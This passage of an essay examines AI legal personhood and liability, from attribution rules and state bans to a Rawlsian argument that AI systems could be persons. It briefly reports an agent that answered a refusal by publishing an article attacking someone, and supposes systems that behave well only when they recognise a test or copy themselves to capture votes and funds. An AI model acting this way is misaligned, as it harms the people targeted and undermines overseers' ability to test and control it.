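| Autonomy and initiative | How far the system went beyond what a human directed | Very far, if the operator's account is true |
| Goal persistence | Whether it kept pursuing an aim despite obstacles | It answered a refusal with research and an article |
| Inducement of reliance | Whether its design invites trust or emotional attachment | Little sign of this |
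| Opacity | Whether anyone, including its makers, can explain what it did | Considerable, since outsiders cannot see the operator's messages |
| Deployment context | Whether the setting is high-risk or the users are vulnerable | A volunteer project, but with freedom to publish about named people |

Only the first two factors describe conduct from which one would infer a person's intention. Inducement of reliance concerns a choice by the designers, and opacity is not evidence of intention, since a broken lift can be opaque too. These two make more sense as reasons to place the burden on whoever designed or deployed the system. This fits Gervais and Nay's purpose, since they treat AI as "the means of attribution, not its target". The factors are a proposal, not an established legal test, and Mondaq recommends them to lawyers only as a framework for analysis.

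A court using this approach could find that the agent's article was a deliberate attack and make the operator pay for it, without recognising the agent as an actor. The operator would not be able to use the excuse that nobody had ordered the attack. California adopted a similar rule in 2025. Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still dispute causation and fault. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

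Article 14 of the Argentine draft is also mainly a rule of attribution. It assigns damage done by AI systems to a company, which holds the legal status. On this reading, the draft is less radical than either Milei or Harari suggested. Its weak point is governance, because a victim gains little if the responsible company has no money.

Attribution determines who pays, but it doesn't require anyone to ask the agent for its reasons, accept its apology or decide whether to trust it again.

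### Electronic persons and state bans

Politicians had considered legal personality for machines before Milei. In a non-binding resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The official quoted by elDiarioAR confirms that the European Union does not recognise it.

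Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Both laws are still in force. They are compatible with much of article 14 of Milei's plan, which gives legal personality to a company and none to the software. A ban on AI personhood doesn't by itself prevent a human owner from leaving a company's daily business to an agent. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 contrasts more directly with the plan, because it would also prohibit AI systems from serving as directors or officers of a company.

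## The argument that AI systems could be persons in Rawls's sense

When Idaho's legislature denied personhood to AI, it treated the matter as its own to decide. Many philosophers think that some beings have a claim to equal treatment whatever the law says, and that a state wrongs them by ignoring that claim. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that a future AI system could have such a claim even if it felt nothing.

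The argument relies on John Rawls (1921–2002), an American political philosopher. In *Political Liberalism*, he asks how citizens who will never agree about religion or morality can live together on fair terms. He defines a person by what someone needs to take part in a society, and he leaves souls and minds out of the definition because citizens disagree about those too.

### The two moral powers

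Rawls thinks of society as a system of fair cooperation that continues from one generation to the next, and taking part in it requires two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what would make one's life worthwhile.

Suppose several farmers share an irrigation channel. A farmer shows a sense of justice when she closes her gate on time although nobody is watching. She uses her capacity for a conception of the good when she decides that farming is worth the hard work, or later gives it up to become a nurse. Without any aims of her own, she would have nothing to use the water for, and if she had aims but no sense of justice, she would take extra water whenever she could get away with it.

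For Rawls, having both powers to a minimum degree is necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in matters of justice. He compares members to points in a circle, where a point near the edge is inside just as much as the centre is. A gifted judge therefore has no higher standing than a neighbour who only just meets the minimum. Rawls calls such members "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", because they can make demands of their institutions in their own name.

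Rawls's definition fits some human beings badly. He includes children because they have the potential to develop the two powers, but he puts off a full discussion of people who lack that potential, and critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum find his treatment of severe intellectual disability inadequate. The argument for artificial persons can still hold if these critics are right, because it assumes only that having the two powers is sufficient for personhood.

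### From cooperation to personhood

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Anyone who has both moral powers to the minimum degree is a person and an equal member of society.
2. What counts as having the powers depends on what they contribute to fair cooperation. They enable someone to offer and keep fair terms, and they give him aims that cooperation can serve.
3. Something without feelings or experiences could do both.
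4. So an AI system with no inner life could have both powers.
5. A liberal state should not require feelings as well, because it would have to rely on a disputed theory of the mind and inspect the inner lives of its members.
6. So an AI system with both powers would be a person, whether or not it felt anything.

The third step is the most surprising. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar defend it for the sense of justice by asking why Rawls wants citizens to act from fair principles and not just in line with them. He worries that people who obey only while it suits them won't keep doing so, as when a religious minority supports tolerance until it becomes the majority. So he needs citizens who keep to fair terms even when they would gain by cheating, and a machine could do that without feeling anything.

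To show that an AI system could have a conception of the good, proponents of this argument describe an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether it makes her happy. Rawls would accept this as a view of a worthwhile life. An AI system could be similarly devoted to scientific research, and computing power, funding and protection from interference would help it succeed. But the artist presumably still minds when someone ruins a painting, so her example shows that aims need not be about feelings, not that something without feelings can have aims. Showing that would require accepting that wanting something can consist in being reliably disposed to bring it about, and philosophers of mind disagree about this.

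### Requiring feeling as well

To support the fifth step, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine AI systems that have worked alongside people, followed all the rules and formed aims of their own. When it is time to divide the proceeds, the people tell the systems they will get nothing, because they have no experiences and so don't really understand justice. The systems could never earn a share, whatever they did or said. Anyone who defends these terms has to explain what real understanding would add to cooperation that the systems' conduct doesn't.

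In another example, an upgrade gives a system that already has both powers as much feeling as a shrimp. If persons had to be sentient (able to feel), the upgrade would take the system from the standing of a chair to that of a citizen, which seems out of proportion to such a small change. The example is weaker than it looks, because a small change is often the last thing someone needs to qualify, as when she gains the vote at midnight on her eighteenth birthday. The objection to requiring sentience has to be that feeling, unlike maturity, is irrelevant to being a citizen, and the example of the shared proceeds already makes that point.

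The appeal to neutrality is also open to objection. As long as all candidates for citizenship were human, Rawls could leave consciousness out of his definition without favouring anyone, since both sides of the dispute accepted the same people. Once the candidates include some that may feel nothing, leaving consciousness out admits them, and citizens who think that only feeling beings can have claims will regard the result as partisan. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can reply that feeling contributes nothing to fair cooperation, but their case then rests on the argument about cooperation, and neutrality adds little to it.

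### Testing for a sense of justice

Language models can already explain Rawls's theory well enough to pass a graduate examination, so explaining it well is poor evidence that a system has a sense of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest testing what a system does as circumstances change. Researchers could place it in a simulated democracy, first in the majority and then in the minority, and see whether it supports the same rights both times. They could also reword the cases or run them over long periods. Nobody could test a human being under so many controlled variations.

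A system might behave well only because it recognises the test, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge. Researchers can partly get around this by examining the system's internal workings, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. They can alter the system's internal representation of an idea and see whether its conclusion changes. Suppose a system divides some money equally and says it did so because equal shares are fair. If suppressing its representation of fairness doesn't change how it divides the money, the stated reason probably wasn't the cause. Davidson's account of action calls for this kind of evidence.

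Reliable conduct alone isn't enough. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that a monitoring program that blocks a system's unjust proposals could do the job that moral motives do in people. But a clerk who keeps trying to open a locked till isn't honest, even if the money is safe. A system that needs constant blocking is like that clerk, so the principles have to guide what it proposes.

### Testing for a conception of the good

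A conception of the good is harder to test for, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that doing so needs both new experiments and more philosophical work. Any chatbot can state its values on request. Better evidence would be a system that pursued the same ends across different tasks and users, spent a limited budget on them when it could have succeeded more easily elsewhere, and revised them in response to good reasons but not mere insistence. The agents on the simulated islands chose their own games, and some kept at them for hours, which is a start but falls well short of showing that they have a view of what makes an existence worthwhile.

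Another doubt is whether the ends are the system's own, since its developers trained it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that families and schools shape people's values too, and that people can still revise them. But developers may be able to decide how open to revision a machine's values will be, which parents cannot do for a child. A system trained to want only its owner's success could still be persistent and make sacrifices. To find out whether it had the power Rawls describes, researchers would have to see whether good reasons could ever lead it away from what its makers wanted.

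Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that no present system has either power. They call language models "deeply inconstant" in practice, despite the models' command of moral theory. In a 2025 study that Lazar co-wrote, models reasoned about moral cases as well as humans or better when the important features were obvious, but worse than humans when they were not. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider it "presently fanciful" that an AI agent could pursue a conception of the good over a lifetime, as people do. They also doubt that the powers will emerge by themselves. Developers would have to deliberately build systems with lasting memory and stable commitments, so societies still have time to decide whether anyone should.

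### The circumstances of justice

Rawls holds that fair cooperation is possible and necessary only under certain conditions, which he calls the circumstances of justice. Many people live in the same territory, and their abilities are similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest. Everyone is open to attack, and others can join forces to block anyone's plans. Resources are scarce enough that people gain from working together, but not so scarce that cooperation breaks down. Under these conditions, even people who think mainly of themselves have a reason to accept fair terms.

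An artificial person might be able to cooperate with people but have no reason to. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods have no need to live in a city. An artificial person could copy itself easily and be in many places at once. With enough backups, it could survive the destruction of any one data centre and last indefinitely. It would need computing power and electricity instead of food and shelter, so it might depend less on what people produce.

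People could also be the stronger party. Data centres need electricity that people control, and an artificial person whose owner can switch it off is weaker than any citizen. People would then have little selfish reason to offer it fair terms. The circumstances of justice explain why parties of similar strength would agree to be just, but they give much less protection to a party at the mercy of the others.

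Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe four possible responses to artificial persons: add the capacity to feel to Rawls's definition of a person, abandon the definition, extend the existing principles of justice to artificial persons, or keep the definition and work out new principles. They favour the last. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, likewise warn against simply applying current human norms to digital minds. Voting and the division of resources are two areas where doing so would cause problems.

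### One member becomes a thousand

Imagine a village with 500 adults and one artificial person, whom everyone accepts as an equal member. The village is about to share out €501,000 equally and vote on building a data centre. (Rawls's principles allow some unequal shares, but equal ones keep the arithmetic simple.) The artificial person and 100 of the adults support the data centre, and the other 400 oppose it. The night before the money is shared out and the vote is held, the artificial person makes 999 copies of itself.

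If *n* is the number of people and *k* the number of artificial members, the artificial members' part of the fund is

*k* / (*n* + *k*)

which rises overnight from 1/501, or 0.2 per cent, to 1,000/1,500, or 67 per cent.

| | Before copying | After copying, if every copy counts |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the data centre | 101 | 1,100 |
| Votes against | 400 | 400 |
| Payment to each member | €1,000 | €334 |
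| Total for the artificial members | €1,000 | €334,000 |
| Total for the 500 people | €500,000 | €167,000 |

If the copies merge again after the payment, a single member has €334,000. The village can't turn the copies away for having done no work, because Rawls doesn't make a fair share depend on how much someone has contributed. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) had already pointed out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that mass-produced digital minds could have claims to resources and influence far exceeding those of humans.

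Villagers might make new copies wait before they can vote. In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers this remedy for a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who creates a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. He suggests seven years, a typical wait before immigrants can apply for citizenship, but thinks the duplicates could still cause political chaos after a few elections. In the village, the same wait would only delay the copies' 999 votes by seven years.

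Alternatively, all the copies could share one vote and one payment. This removes the incentive to copy, and it is fair at first, when the copies all want the same thing. But suppose that ten years later one copy runs the clinic, another keeps the archive, and they disagree about most village business. Each now has its own conception of the good and answers for its own work but still has only a thousandth of a vote.

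The village could also require its members' consent before anyone makes a copy, as a country controls immigration. This would be stricter than the rule for children, who also become voters but whose parents don't need their neighbours' permission to have them. The stricter rule is justified because a copy can vote at once and is sure to agree with the original, while a child has to grow up first and may not vote as its parents want. The village would still have to deal with copies that somebody had made without permission.

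*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) proposes the simpler rule that only natural persons may vote online, with one vote each, which excludes bots and multiple identities. This rule is sensible as long as no machine has the moral powers. If a machine had them, the rule would exclude an equal because it was hard to count, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that inconvenience is no reason to deny that someone is a person.

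### Persons as communities define them

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ideas of a person. The first is a rational being that uses words, which they think machines now are. The second is a participant in a political community. It is unclear whether machines are persons in this second sense, because that depends partly on whether people recognise their behaviour as social and appropriate.

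In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues ask which rights and duties it would be useful to assign, rather than what a person really is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties attached to something that others can identify, communicate with and penalise. A community can assign some of these without the others, for instance by letting an AI agent sign contracts and pay fines but not vote. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people without claiming that it is conscious.

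The main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there is no owner to sue. A community could give such an agent rights to own property, make contracts and continue to exist, along with duties to be transparent and avoid harming the wider system. The community would not have to treat the agent as a human's equal, so the thousand copies would not threaten the vote on the data centre.

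This approach suits present systems, which need rules whether or not they are persons in Rawls's sense. But it is little help in deciding who is an actor, since the river has a bundle of rights and never explains or promises anything. Like the relational account of standing, it also has trouble explaining how a community can be wrong to refuse recognition. Leibo and colleagues reply that people can criticise one set of norms by appealing to another. An abolitionist, for example, could remind slave owners of their professed belief in liberty. But Leibo and colleagues also reject any theory that implies most people are irrational or immoral, and where most people accepted slavery, that would count against the abolitionist. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar avoid this problem because, on their view, persons have claims whether or not anyone recognises them.

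### Having nothing at stake

Suppose a river threatens to flood the village. The villagers could lose their homes and one another, while the artificial person could carry on from a backup in another country. It can join the discussion about the dykes, but it won't have to live with the result. It also has no obvious reason to fear a penalty or regret a broken promise, and it would lose as little by apologizing as MJ Rathbun did. One can reasonably object that a participant with nothing at stake advises the others without sharing their world.

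Leibo and colleagues propose giving AI agents something to lose. They cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that agents cannot be deterred unless they own something. As a model, they mention the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that an owner let a slave use for business and that limited the owner's liability. An AI agent might similarly have to deposit money to cover any damage it causes. They add that the agent must not be able to escape a penalty by copying itself under a new identity, so its copies might inherit its bad reputation or spend time on probation.

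A deposit protects the villagers, but it gives the agent a stake only if the agent has a use for the money. The better reply to the objection comes from Rawls's second power. Someone has a stake if events can defeat his ends. Suppose the artificial person has spent ten years recording the village's dialect with the people who still speak it. A flood that scattered those speakers would end the project, and no backup could restore it. The artificial person would lose less than its neighbours, but so would a villager with a second home in the hills, and he still shares their world.

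The reply works only if the artificial person's ends are hard to abandon. If it could switch from the dialect to chess when the flood came, it would lose nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that AI systems may find it easier than people to change their conception of the good, which they count in favour of artificial persons because Rawls requires citizens to be capable of it. But people usually change theirs slowly and with some difficulty, which is part of why defeat is serious for them. An artificial person would need ends that it could change for good reasons but could not drop merely to avoid a loss. Someone who believes that every real loss is felt will still reject the reply, and will probably have rejected the third step of the argument too.

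### Equality with and without difference

Equals in Rawls's sense can be identical. All thousand copies have both moral powers when they are first created, so each counts as an equal, although they would all make the same speech. Arendt also requires equals to be distinct, so on her account the copies would add at most one participant to the village meeting, and giving each a turn to speak would only crowd out the villagers.

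Arendt also expects more from each participant than Rawls does. A person in Rawls's sense could keep every fair rule, spend his life on a private hobby and never start anything with anyone else. He would have a full set of claims, but his neighbours would hardly know who he was. However, Rawls's powers fill a gap in her account. She takes people to be equals because they are human, which gives no reason to accept or reject a machine. The ability to make claims on others, accept theirs and keep to fair terms gives such a reason, and it does not depend on birth.

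The bundles that Leibo and colleagues describe would usually grant less than equality. An agent that can own property and pay fines, but has no say in the rules, is much like a foreign trader in an ancient Greek city. In Arendt's terms, it would be present in the city without taking part in its politics. This status seems right for a system that lacks the moral powers but unjust for one that has them.

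Rawls and Arendt disagree most about the copies on their first day. If the copies then work in different places, answer to different people and begin to argue with one another, Arendt's reason for counting them as one participant weakens, as does the villagers' reason for giving them a single vote.
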